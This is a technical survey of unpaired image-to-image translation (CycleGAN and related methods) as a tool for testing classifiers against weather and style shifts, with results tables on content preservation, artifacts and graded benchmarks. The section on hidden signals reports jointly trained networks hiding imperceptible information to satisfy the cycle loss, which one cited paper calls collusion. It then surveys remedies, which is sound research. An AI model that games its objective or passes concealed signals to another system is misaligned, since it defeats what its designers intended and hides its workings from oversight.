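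That classifier was only 80 per cent accurate, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the extreme cases are caricatures. For comparison, they trained two kinds of model on paired scans. The one that minimised pixel error without an adversarial loss was the most stable, and failed clearly only when its training data contained no tumours. The comparison is not quite even, because the share of tumours was the same in both domains for the paired models but differed for the CycleGANs.

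Cohen and colleagues advised against showing doctors such translations for diagnosis, but did not object to using them as extra training data for a classifier. Testing a classifier is closer to diagnosis, because a translation that erases a single tumour can make a correct answer look like an error. When testers assemble the two collections, they can balance the classes they know about but not features that nobody has labelled.

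### Why trained translators often keep the content

CycleGAN can turn a horse into a zebra in the same pose, which is surprising given how many wrong solutions there are. In the brain scan example, the model trained without an identity loss learned the correct orientation even though its loss barely penalised mirrored outputs. Something other than the loss must have favoured that orientation, and the same may be true of the horse's pose.

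The architecture is a likely reason why the translator changes an object's appearance more readily than its position. A convolutional translator applies the same small filters everywhere in the image. It can darken a car with a few filters, but moving the car to the other side of the road would require passing information about it across the image through many layers. The residual blocks also favour small changes.

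De Bézenac and colleagues tested this preference for small changes with handwritten 0s and 1s. In the first domain, the 0s were on the left and the 1s on the right. In the second, the sides were reversed. A translator can match the domains by changing the digit and keeping its position, or by keeping the digit and moving it across. CycleGAN changed the digit in place for 99.9 per cent of the test images and never moved one correctly. Changing a 0 into a 1 in place alters fewer pixels than moving it, but if the digit is the label, it also changes the label. A tester who translates traffic signs could have the same problem, because a 30 and an 80 differ by only a few pixels.

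The preference also depends on the scale of the initial weights. In a toy problem with points in a plane, de Bézenac and colleagues found that CycleGAN recovered the right pairing when this scale was 0.01, but not when it was 1. A residual network with small initial weights starts out returning its input almost unchanged, and training probably settles on a solution close to that. This evidence supports the explanation, but it comes from problems with one or two dimensions, so it does not show how strong the effect is for photographs.

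Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) proposed a different explanation in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*. They suggest that the simplest map that matches the two distributions usually preserves content. They measure a map's complexity by the smallest number of layers a network needs to compute it. In their illustration, each domain is a line segment in the plane with points spread evenly along it. Infinitely many maps carry one segment to the other and preserve the even spread, but a network with a single hidden layer of two neurons can represent only two of them: the map that keeps the order of the points and the map that reverses it. More elaborate rearrangements need more layers, so choosing the simplest map rules them out but does not rule out the reversal.

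If they are right, adding layers should make content less secure. Galanti and colleagues tested this by translating photographs of faces with DiscoGAN. They measured how similar a face-recognition network's description of each person was before and after translation, and also how far the translations were from the target distribution (the discrepancy). For changing blond hair to black, the results were:

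| Layers | Similarity to the original face | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.365 | 0.467 |
| 6 | 0.287 | 0.214 |
| 8 | 0.240 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 0.106 | 0.097 |
| 12 | 0.091 | 0.094 |
| 14 | 0.087 | 0.081 |

Going from eight layers to ten barely changes the discrepancy but cuts the similarity by more than half. Someone who monitored only the adversarial loss would not notice that the translator had stopped preserving the person's identity.

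They also searched for reshufflings by training DiscoGAN to translate a collection to itself, with a reward for moving away from the identity. They found none on faces, shoes or handbags. Small networks returned their input despite the reward, larger ones changed the background colour, and the largest produced other maps that failed the round trip. This seems to conflict with the permuted digits that Moriakov and colleagues found, but the two studies used different networks and different data. The data may explain the difference, since digits form ten compact groups that a network can swap whole, while faces vary continuously.

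It is uncertain how far these results apply to CycleGAN. Galanti and colleagues avoided it because its discriminator evaluates patches, which could hide the extra freedom that comes with more layers. Their theorem that there are few minimal maps if there are few simple reshufflings also depends on an assumption about the uniqueness of network weights, which had not been proven for networks with several hidden layers. The experiments still give testers a practical reason not to enlarge a translator just because a bigger one produces equally realistic pictures.

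### Choosing a solution on purpose

De Bézenac and colleagues build the preference into the objective instead of relying on the architecture. They define a cost c(x, G(x)) for each translation and look for the map that matches the distributions at the lowest average cost, which is the optimal transport problem. If the cost is a strictly convex function of the difference between the two images, exactly one map is optimal. The user has to choose a cost that reflects what counts as content. To make the translator move the digits instead of changing them, de Bézenac and colleagues removed position-related features from the cost, and 83.4 per cent of the test images then came out as intended.

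Another proposal, *Multi-domain image generation and translation with identifiability guarantees*, also restricts how much may change, but uses several domains at once.

Shrestha and Fu use labels instead. They divide both domains into groups by a trait that the translation should keep, such as hair colour when turning photographs of faces into cartoons. A single translator G must match every group in X with the corresponding group in Y, and each group has its own discriminators. This removes most reshufflings, because the same m would have to preserve every group's distribution.

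In the example of the car ahead, suppose the average distance is 20 metres in towns and 50 metres on motorways. The reflection is 40 − x for towns and 100 − x for motorways. Neither preserves both distributions, so requiring the translator to match towns with towns and motorways with motorways rules out both. Shrestha and Fu prove that only the content-preserving map remains if the groups are diverse enough. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) extends the method to flow models.

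Matching within groups also works when the classes that define the groups are more common in one domain than in the other, because lorries only have to match lorries. Other differences remain a problem, such as pedestrians appearing in a larger share of the lorry images in one domain. Every training image in both domains needs a group label, although Shrestha and Fu suggest that CLIP, a network that relates images to text, can supply missing ones. A tester with labelled rainy photographs could also run the classifier on them directly, and would then need the translator mainly to compare the same scene in different weather.

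The theory also assumes that each image in one domain corresponds to exactly one image in the other. Fog can break this assumption by completely hiding a distant car, so that two different clear scenes have the same foggy version. In that case, no invertible content-preserving map exists, so the theorem cannot be used to identify one.

### One matched pair and a sparse Jacobian

Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, replace the group labels with a single known pair, an image x and its correct translation y. They also assume that the Jacobian of the content-preserving map is sparse. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives whose entry in row i and column j measures how output pixel i responds to a small change in input pixel j. It is sparse if most entries are zero, so that each input pixel affects only a few output pixels.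 The precise condition is that, for every input pixel, some set of output pixels has that input pixel as its only common influence.

Their method looks for the invertible map with the sparsest Jacobian among those that match the distributions and translate the known image correctly. The proof that this finds the content-preserving map has three steps:

1. Sparsity limits the possible errors to rearranging the input pixels and applying a separate invertible function to each.
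2. Matching the distributions leaves only a finite number of these errors. For a single number with a continuous distribution, the only smooth reshuffling besides the identity is the exchange of percentiles described above. For an image with D pixel values, at most D! × 2^D combinations remain, or eight when D = 2.
3. The known pair eliminates all the wrong combinations with probability one. The reflection 60 − x, for example, leaves only the distance of 30 metres unchanged, so a pair of pictures with the car at any other distance rules it out.

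Computing the whole Jacobian of an image translator would take too long, so Shrestha and colleagues slightly change a few randomly chosen input values and penalise the total change in the output.

They tested the method on two tasks that include a 90-degree rotation, which makes content errors easy to provoke. One task turns MNIST digits into rotated digits, and the other turns outline drawings of shoes into rotated photographs. The table gives root-mean-square pixel error for the digits and LPIPS, a distance between images based on a vision network's features, for the shoes. Lower is better for both.

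| Method | Extra information | Digits | Shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs and sparse Jacobian | 1 pair for digits, 10 for shoes | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Matching within groups | Digit labels, shoe types | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| CycleGAN | None | 0.60 | 0.65 |

On the digits, one known pair helped more than labels for the whole collection. A further experiment showed that the method needs both the sparsity penalty and the known pair. Matching the distributions alone gave an error of 0.50. Adding only the penalty raised it to 0.63, and adding only the pair raised it to 0.65, while adding both lowered it to 0.20.

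The single-pair result is less convincing on the shoes. With one pair the distance was 0.400, slightly worse than the 0.38 that ZeroDIM, another method in the comparison, reached with no pairs. The distance fell to 0.379 with five pairs and 0.320 with ten. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gap between theorem and practice to Jacobians that are only approximately sparse and to imperfect training. They also repeated the digit task with five different pairs and found an average error of 0.367, with a standard deviation of 0.094. They cut the training from 50,000 steps to 20,000 for these runs, which may account for much of the difference from 0.20.

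CycleGAN looks worse on rotations than it would on weather because it tends to leave things in place, which hurts when the whole image has to turn but helps when a street has to stay where it is. The sparsity assumption suits rotation better than weather. Each pixel in a rotated image depends on a small neighbourhood of the original, whereas the right amount of fog at a pixel depends on distance, which a translator has to estimate from the wider scene. CycleGAN's instance normalization also makes every output pixel depend on the whole image, and Shrestha and colleagues had to replace it.

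Even one exact pair may be hard to obtain for weather. Two photographs of the same street, one in sunshine and one in rain, usually also differ in traffic and daylight. The theorem does not cover pairs that match only approximately.

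## Hidden signals in translated images

A street map omits roof colours and most trees, so many different aerial photographs correspond to the same map. The cycle loss still rewards F for recovering the exact photograph, and CycleGAN's translators do so by hiding the missing detail in the map. Researchers call this steganography, after the practice of hiding a message in an ordinary-looking picture.

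### Why hidden detail lowers the loss

Suppose two photographs of a house differ only in the brightness of the roof, which is 0.3 in one and 0.7 in the other. Every roof on the map has a brightness of 0.8. If G outputs exactly 0.8 for both photographs, F receives the same input twice and must return the same brightness twice. Its average error is then at least 0.2, which adds at least 2 to the loss when λ is 10. If G instead outputs 0.800 for the dark roof and 0.804 for the light one, F can learn to return 0.3 and 0.7, which reduces this part of the loss to zero. The two outputs differ by about one of the 256 brightness levels that an ordinary image file can store, so a viewer could not see the difference. The adversarial loss rises only if D_Y learns to detect it.

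A map of 256 by 256 pixels has plenty of room for hidden signals. It contains 196,608 colour values, and the last binary digits of these values can together hold about 24 kilobytes, roughly the size of a good JPEG copy of the photograph.

### What noise does to the reconstruction

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. They then translated a new photograph into a map and back. One white roof in the photograph had a pattern of black dots. The roof was solid grey in the map, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. When they amplified the map's local contrast, they found fine variation in areas that had looked flat.

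To find out how the translators stored the detail, they added random noise z to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

V = E[‖F(G(x) + z) − F(G(x))‖₁]

Averaged over 50 photographs, V came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or three brightness levels, which is too little to see. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, did little damage. F therefore depended mostly on faint variation from one pixel to the next, and much less on the broad shapes and colours that a person sees in the map.

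In another experiment, Chu and colleagues took two copies of a photograph and edited a tree into a grass field in each, at a different place. Each tree changed the map slightly. When they added both changes to the original map, F drew both trees, so the signals for separate details can be added together. But when they added one tree's signal to an entirely different map, F did not always draw a tree.

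Chu and colleagues interpret training as a cooperative adversarial attack. An ordinary adversarial attack makes a tiny change to an image so that a fixed network gives a chosen wrong output. They attacked F, the network that turns maps into photographs, by taking an arbitrary map y₀ and a target photograph x* and adjusting the map step by step to minimise ‖F(y) − x*‖. The final map looked the same as y₀, but F turned it into the target photograph. The cycle loss ‖F(G(x)) − x‖ has the same form, except that G produces the map. Since training also adjusts F to lower this loss, F becomes easier to attack. As training went on, successful attacks needed smaller changes to the map.

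*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a case of collusion, in which networks trained together satisfy an objective without doing what its designers intended.

### From maps to weather

Fog and darkness also remove detail, so hidden signals could lower the cycle loss in these translations in the same way. Porav, Musat and Newman describe the problem for day-to-night images in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs* (2019) and say that the hidden signals make the images less suitable as training data.

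A CycleGAN can hide a signal in its translated images even when the translation removes no detail. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, trained a CycleGAN to replace one computer-rendered actor with another while keeping the pose, background and lighting the same. Each image had exactly one correct counterpart, but the reconstructions were still unusually sensitive to faint noise. Clear-to-rainy translation may therefore have the same problem even when the rain obscures no detail.

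A hidden signal can allow accurate reconstruction even when the translation is wrong. In one frame from a driving game, CycleGAN labelled a car partly as building and partly as tree, but F still restored the car almost perfectly.

### A failure that is not about the weather

Chu and colleagues measured the effect of faint noise on F, not on a classifier, so applying their result to classifier testing is an inference. Suppose that h recognises a lorry in a clear photograph but not in G's rainy version. Besides the rain, the rainy version may contain a hidden signal or marks left by the generator. If these faint differences caused the failure, a tester who sees only the rain will wrongly attribute the failure to it.

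The hidden signal by itself is probably less dangerous to h than a deliberate attack of the same size, because training shapes the signal to affect F, and even F did not respond reliably when the signal came with the wrong map. The risk is greater if someone both trains and tests h on translated images. h could then learn to use hidden detail that photos of real rain lack, which would make its test score too high.

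Generator artifacts are a separate problem, because they appear even without a hidden signal. The last layers of a CycleGAN translator enlarge a 64 by 64 grid to a full picture by doubling its width and height twice. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, explain that each doubling is equivalent to inserting a zero after every value, so that the row (5, 7) becomes (5, 0, 7, 0), and then applying a filter to fill the gaps. Inserting zeros copies the picture's slow variation into the high frequencies, where it becomes rapid variation. The filter should remove this copy, but training does not guarantee that it will. Whatever remains can appear as a faint checkerboard.

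A network can easily learn to detect these artifacts. Zhang, Karaman and Chang trained one on the frequency spectra of images to distinguish real horses from CycleGAN's horses. It then averaged 92.9 per cent accuracy over 14 categories, including paintings and street scenes. A road classifier isn't trained to detect the artifacts, so its labels may not depend on them at all. Any effect may also depend on the classifier's architecture. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers* (2023) reports that networks with different architectures learn to detect different artifacts. So if two classifiers have different failure rates on the same translated rain, part of the gap could come from the artifacts.

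*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) lists high-frequency distortion among three likely reasons why images from text-to-image models are worse than real photographs for training classifiers. The paper covers classifiers trained on generated images and tested on real ones. Testing with translated images is the reverse, so the finding does not show how often translated weather causes false failures.

### Checking whether the artifact is to blame

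A quick control is to compress or slightly blur the translated image and run the classifier again. If the classifier now gives the correct label and the rain looks the same, the failure depended on fine detail. Chu and colleagues also tried compression and noise, but they tested the effect on the translator that converts the image back, not on a classifier.

Compression also leaves traces of its own. According to *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025), a detector of generated images that had trained on JPEG-compressed real pictures relied entirely on those traces. The clear photographs therefore need the same treatment as the rainy ones. Imagine these error rates:

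| Images | Uncompressed | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs | 2% | 3% |
| Translated rain | 12% | 5% |

The rain seems to add ten percentage points of error before compression but adds two afterwards, so most of its apparent effect depended on fine detail. That detail is not necessarily an artifact, since compression can also erase thin streaks of rain.

If the failures persist, the weather is still not necessarily the cause, because light compression can destroy a hidden signal without removing the generator's fingerprint. *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018) describes a method that uses this fingerprint to identify which generator made an image. The method was 90.3 per cent accurate on uncompressed images and 90.1 per cent after JPEG compression at a quality setting of 95.

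The round trip F(G(x)) is another control because it has passed through both translators but is back in the original style. If h fails on it as well as on the rainy version, rain is an unlikely explanation. There is some evidence that such images carry the relevant artifacts. Zhang, Karaman and Chang trained a generator with CycleGAN's architecture to reproduce its input. A detector trained only on real horse images and these reproductions recognised CycleGAN's images with an average accuracy of 94.0 per cent over the 14 categories. When the detector was trained on winter landscapes instead, the average was 72.4 per cent.

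Passing the round-trip test is less informative than failing it. F uses the hidden signal to rebuild the photograph, so the signal that affected h's output on G(x) may be gone from F(G(x)). The test is better suited to checking for artifacts that both translators leave than for the hidden signal in the rainy picture.

Testers can also compare translated images with real images of the same style. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, did so for night scenes from wildlife cameras and roads. They made the night images with CycleGAN-Turbo, a translator built on a diffusion model, and checked whether a classifier or object detector represented them internally in much the same way as real night images. They used this measure instead of visual quality because they wanted to predict how a network would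 behave. Adding the translated images to a test set made it easier to distinguish networks that had trained on night scenes from those that had not. This supports using translated images to compare networks, but a network's failure on an individual image can still come from a translation artifact.

### Training translators without the hidden signal

Most remedies damage the picture between G and F during training, so that a faint signal no longer helps. Bashkirova and colleagues add random noise to G(x) before F receives it:

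E[‖F(G(x) + noise) − x‖₁]

For the game frames and maps, the noise had a standard deviation of about eight brightness levels. The researchers also tried an extra discriminator instead of noise. It receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and learns to pick out the reconstruction, while the translators learn to make the two hard to tell apart.

To measure how much F relied on hidden detail, they rounded each pixel of a translated label map to the nearest colour in the proper palette. This removes the faint variation but keeps the visible map. They then measured the rise in reconstruction error, which they call reconstruction honesty. Lower is better for every measure in the table except IoU, the overlap with the correct labels.

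| Task and measure | CycleGAN | With noise | With extra discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game frames to labels: IoU | 0.157 | 0.167 | 0.169 |
| Game frames: rise in error after rounding | 27.4 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| Game frames: sensitivity to noise | 447 | 94 | 213 |
| Aerial photographs to maps: IoU | 0.175 | 0.187 | 0.184 |
| Aerial photographs: rise in error after rounding | 21.8 | 12.3 | 7.5 |
| Aerial photographs: sensitivity to noise | 251 | 222 | 235 |
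| Actor to actor: squared error | 32.5 | 22.2 | 23.6 |
| Actor to actor: sensitivity to noise | 6.5 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

Both defences reduce the reliance on hidden detail far more than they improve the translations. For the game frames, Bashkirova and colleagues also lowered the weights of the cycle loss, so the defences account for only part of the large drops in reliance. For aerial photographs, they kept the original weights with the noise defence, and sensitivity to noise fell by only 12 per cent. The extra discriminator also left some hidden information in place, such as road markings.

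In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) translated drawings of ellipses into microscope images of cell nuclei to train a network that outlines nuclei. In one bad case, the ordinary CycleGAN drew a single visible nucleus, but F recovered almost the entire drawing. They added a low-pass filter, which removes rapid variation by setting the highest half of the generated image's frequencies to zero before F receives it. The discriminator still receives the unfiltered image.

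They trained the outlining network on the generated images, each paired with the drawing that F reconstructed from it, and tested it on real microscope images. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of nuclei found. The strict score requires a closer match between the outlines.

| CycleGAN version | F1 | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|
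| Original | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| Low-pass filter | 74.0 | 67.4 |
| Denoising network | 74.7 | 62.4 |
| Random noise | 50.3 | 44.5 |

The denoising network, which Porav and colleagues proposed for night images, did slightly better than the filter on the ordinary score and worse on the strict one. The scores for random noise had a standard deviation of 37 points over three runs, which Utz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. On a second, more uniform collection of nuclei, the filter raised the ordinary score only from 92.1 to 94.1.

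With the filter, G could still leave out ellipses, but the reconstruction matched the generated image and left them out too. This suggests a further use in testing. If a translator trained this way removes a pedestrian, F should have trouble restoring the pedestrian, so the round trip could reveal a loss of content that an ordinary CycleGAN would conceal.

Rounding can also be part of the training. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, trained a network to label street scenes and a second network to rebuild each photograph from the labels. Rounding the label scores to four levels before the rebuilding step raised the average IoU from 39.4 to 45.1 per cent, but rounding to two levels cut it to 7.7 per cent. Random noise gave 38.7 to 42.1 per cent, with no steady trend as the noise grew, so differences of two or three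 points may be due to chance.

*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the hidden information a separate channel instead of only suppressing it. When a brain scan with a tumour passes through the backward cycle, an extra network marks the features that have no counterpart in the other domain. These features bypass the translated picture and go directly to the network that reconstructs the scan. During training, G also receives them when it translates healthy scans, so its output can pass the discriminator without G inventing tumours. After training, G translates scans without them.

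In a test on images of healthy brains, a tumour detector wrongly marked 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels as tumour in CycleGAN's translations and 1.1 in StegoGAN's. StegoGAN could help with weather translation if, for example, umbrellas appear only in the rainy photographs. But the user has to tune how readily the network treats a feature as having no counterpart, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge is a subjective choice. A tester would have to decide, for example, whether headlights reflected in a wet road are part of the rain or extra objects that G should not add.

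## Setting the strength of a style change and searching for failures

A CycleGAN translator turns each clear-weather photograph into one rainy picture, with rain about as heavy as in its training images. To measure how much rain a classifier can tolerate, a tester needs pictures ranging from drizzle to downpour, and certification requires that range to be continuous. The simplest way to produce the range is to blend the photograph with its translation. Testers can also give the generator an extra input, either the strength δ or a style code, which is a short list of numbers that selects one of many versions of the weather.

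### Straight lines between two pictures

A blend is a weighted average of the photograph and its translation at every pixel:

(1 − δ)·x + δ·G(x)

In the earlier three-pixel example, the clear picture was (0.9, 0.5, 0.3) and its rainy version was (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), so the blend at δ = 0.5 is (0.75, 0.45, 0.35). Blending works with any trained translator and takes almost no computation. But it gradually adds any hidden signal or checkerboard pattern from the translated picture along with the rain.

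A generator that receives δ could in principle do better, for example by adding more raindrops as δ increases. But a clear collection and a rainy collection don't show which pictures should count as δ = 0.5, so the training objective has to define the intermediate strengths. GCert, the certification method that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, does this with a continuity loss. The loss takes two strengths, δ₁ and δ₂, and a random number η between 0 and 1. It then compares the picture at the mixed strength with a mixture of the two pictures:

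L_cont = E[‖G(x, (1 − η)δ₁ + ηδ₂) − (1 − η)G(x, δ₁) − ηG(x, δ₂)‖²]

This is evidently the intended form. The published formula has a sign error that changes the mixture to ηG(x, δ₂) − (1 − η)G(x, δ₁). At η = 0, the picture G(x, δ₁) would then have to equal its own negative, which is possible only if all its values are zero. The released code does not make clear which sign was intended. The README of Yuan, Wang and Su's *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper* (2023) repeats the minus sign in its example, which trains an ordinary generative adversarial network. For styles, the README refers users to the CycleGAN code without showing how to add δ.

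With the sign corrected, set δ₁ = 0 and δ₂ = 1. The mixed strength is then η itself, so zero loss means that

G(x, δ) = (1 − δ)·G(x, 0) + δ·G(x, 1)

for every δ from 0 to 1. If the generator also returns the original photograph at δ = 0, this is exactly the blend above. Conversely, every blend has zero continuity loss, whichever two strengths the loss compares. A tester with an ordinary CycleGAN translator can therefore satisfy the loss perfectly by averaging two pictures, without any retraining. Real training only approximates zero loss, so a trained generator may depart slightly from the straight line.

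The loss is much more restrictive for the ordinary generator in the README, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture. If the loss were zero, the midpoint between any two lists would produce the average of their pictures, so the midpoint between two faces would look like a double exposure. A photograph and its translation usually line up, so their average looks more natural. A straight path also simplifies certification, because the verifier only has to consider a line segment of images.

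### Fog at half strength

Whether a blend resembles milder weather can be checked for fog, which has a simple optical model. The brightness I of a pixel is

I = J·t + A(1 − t)

where J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. Take a dark lorry with J = 0.2 in white fog with A = 1, and let t be 0.25 at full density. The lorry's brightness is then 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.75 = 0.80. Light fades exponentially with density and distance, so halving the density changes t to √0.25 = 0.5 and the brightness to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.60. A half blend of the clear and foggy pictures gives (0.20 + 0.80)/2 = 0.50.

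At this pixel, the half blend looks like fog with t = 0.625, or about 34 per cent of full density. The matching density depends on distance, so the tester cannot simply relabel the scale. The table gives t, the share of an object's contrast that remains, at several distances, taking the lorry to be 100 metres away.

| Distance | Full density | Half density | Half blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
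| 100 m | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 200 m | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 400 m | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

A half blend keeps at least half of an object's contrast, even if the object would be almost invisible in real fog of half the density. Suppose a network stops recognising a lorry at 200 metres when the lorry's contrast falls to 0.25. It would fail at half the fog density, but in the blend it would not fail until δ = 0.8. A tester who read δ as fog density would overestimate how much fog the network can handle.

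Rain and snow have a similar problem. Real light rain has fewer drops, but a blend keeps every drop from the full translation and makes it more transparent. Painting styles such as Monet's have no physical standard for half strength, so a blend is as defensible as any other definition.

Even at full strength, the weather may not look realistic. According to its README, GCert takes its weather filters from imgaug, a library of hand-written image effects. Using real fog photographs would change the full-strength image, but blending would still distort the images at intermediate strengths.

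### Style codes and worst-case weather

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) used style codes to train classifiers on difficult weather. Most of its translators were MUNIT (Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation) networks, which, like CycleGAN, learn from unpaired collections of images. An encoder splits an image into a description of its content and a separate style code for conditions such as lighting or snow, and a decoder combines the two into a picture. Changing the code while keeping the content gives the same scene in different conditions.

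The MUNIT style code c has eight numbers, each between 0 and 1, so the pictures G(x, c) made from one photograph form a surface with up to eight dimensions, while a blend gives only a curve. Changing the code can in principle change the position of the snow as well as its amount. However, the codes are not necessarily ordered from mild to severe, so (0.5, …, 0.5) may not produce half as much snow as (1, …, 1). Style codes are therefore better suited to searching for failures than to plotting accuracy against strength.

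Robey and colleagues trained a classifier h to do well on the hardest version of each photograph:

min over h: E[max over c: loss(h(G(x, c)), correct label)]

Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so they tried three approximations, each with a setting k:

- Model-based robust training (MRT) tries k random sets of codes and trains on the set with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) starts from a code of zeros and takes k steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
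- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws k random codes for each photograph and trains on all the resulting pictures, with no search for hard ones.

A tester can use the same searches to look for failures in a finished classifier. But random draws can miss a code that causes a failure, and gradient steps can stop at a local maximum.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on seven tests from 2020. The tests use images of house numbers (SVHN), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and traffic signs under graded conditions (CURE-TSR). The classifiers trained on labelled images without the change being tested, and the translators also learned from unlabelled images that have the change.

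| Test | Ordinary training | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, brightness | 30.5 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 52.2 |
| SVHN, contrast | 55.9 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| GTSRB, brightness | 40.3 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| GTSRB, contrast | 44.5 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 55.1 |
| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
| CURE-TSR, haze | 57.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 74.6 |
| CURE-TSR, rain | 62.6 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 75.3 |
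| Average | 49.0 | 68.5 | 69.4 | 64.2 |

Most of the improvement comes simply from training on translated images. Random codes raise the average by 19.5 points, and choosing harder codes adds less than one point. The gradient search does much better than random codes on GTSRB brightness but worse on four of the seven tests.

The weak effect of MRT's search may come from choosing codes for a whole batch of images at once. The published pseudocode adds up the losses over the batch and keeps the set of codes with the highest total, so hard codes for some images come with easy codes for others. For a single image, the highest loss in ten random draws would typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above average. For a batch of 64 images with independent losses, the highest batch average in ten draws would typically be only about 0.2 of those standard deviations above average.

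Another experiment tested whether training on mild weather prepares a classifier for severe weather. CURE-TSR grades the severity of its conditions from 0 to 5. Robey and colleagues trained translators on unlabelled images from levels 0 and 2, then trained classifiers with MRT on labelled images from level 0. At level 5, these classifiers reached 70.7 per cent accuracy in snow and 70.1 per cent in haze. Ordinary training reached 60.9 and 47.5 per cent, even though it used labelled images from both levels.

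They also reported gains of up to about 26 points on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial corruptions. These gains came from MDA, so they are not evidence for worst-case search. Under artificial fog, for instance, accuracy rose from 8.7 to 24.6 per cent with MDA, while AugMix, a method that mixes simple hand-written effects, reached 29.1. But AugMix scored only 0.6 to 1.1 per cent on snow, contrast and brightness, below the 2 per cent expected from random guessing among the 50 classes, so something probably went wrong with that baseline.

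A search can also look for the kinds of change that cause failures. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, used StyleGAN2, a generator whose style code controls many separate features of a picture. They trained it on handwritten digits, half of them blurred and noisy. They measured how much a small change to each number in the code lowered the classifier's score for the correct digit, averaged over many pictures. Then, starting from an average digit, they changed one influential number at a time until the score fell to 0.50.

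Of the ten most influential numbers, three added noise, three deformed the digit, three hid part of it and one made it fainter. A developer learns more from this than from a single misclassified picture. But the search can deform a 3 so much that it is no longer a 3, and it moves towards such pictures because they lower the score, so someone still has to check that the label is right.

### Continuous shifts with a diffusion model

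*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) is a test set that combines graded strengths with a check on the labels. It covers 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 14 kinds of change to the pictures. Eight are styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six are conditions, such as snow, rain and fog. It alters pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 2.0 instead of translating photographs. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step according to a text prompt.

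Class names have somewhat different meanings in Stable Diffusion and ImageNet, so Dünkel and colleagues first learned a new prompt word for each class from ImageNet photographs. This lowered the FID between the generated pictures and ImageNet from 33.8 to 27.1 and raised the accuracy of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on those pictures from 68 to 74 per cent.

To control the strength, they used LoRA adapters, small sets of numbers that they add to the model's weights:

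new weights = original weights + δ × adapter

Each adapter learns the difference between a prompt such as "fox" and "fox in heavy snow". Dünkel and colleagues trained 1,400 adapters, one for every combination of class and change, which took about 2,000 hours of GPU time. They made pictures at strengths δ = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 from the same starting noise. The adapter is inactive for the first quarter of the steps, when the model sets the layout, so the fox mostly stays in place as δ increases and the snow builds up around it.

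δ changes the model's weights rather than blending pixels, so a higher δ can add more snow, but it has no physical unit. Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP, a network that relates images to text, to measure how well each picture matched the intended change. Raising δ by 0.5 improved the match in 73 per cent of cases. People could clearly identify the change in 24 per cent of pictures at δ = 1, 49 per cent at 1.5 and 84 per cent at 2.5. A classifier that does well up to δ = 1 may therefore have been tested on images with hardly any snow.

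### Pictures that leave their class

A strong adapter can turn a fox into something else. To measure how often this happens, Dünkel and colleagues generated 24,000 pictures with snow or cartoon style. They removed those made from faulty starting pictures and automatically accepted the easy ones. Two people then labelled each of the remaining pictures, about 2,700, as showing the class, showing part of it or not showing it. Of 2,966 usable starting pictures, 2,740 still clearly showed their class at δ = 1.5 and 2,110 at δ = 2.5.

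Dünkel and colleagues used these labels to test an automatic filter that makes four checks. Two use CLIP to compare the picture with text descriptions of the class, with and without the change. The other two compare the picture with its unaltered version, using image features from CLIP and from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images. The filter discards a picture if at least two checks fail. None of the checks uses a network trained on ImageNet, which reduces the risk of discarding the pictures that are hard for ImageNet classifiers.

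| Filter | Wrong-class pictures removed | Good pictures removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP text check | 90% | 36% |
| Four checks | 88% | 12% |

The good pictures that a filter removes are often the difficult ones, so losing them can make a classifier look more robust than it is. With the CLIP text check alone, ResNet-50 lost less accuracy than it did on the human-labelled pictures. The four-check filter gave an accuracy curve close to the human-labelled one. People then checked 300 pictures from the finished benchmark and found three that did not show their class.

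The filter kept 192,168 of 420,000 pictures, the same number at each strength. It kept a starting picture only if all six of its versions passed, so accuracy at different strengths is measured on the same scenes.
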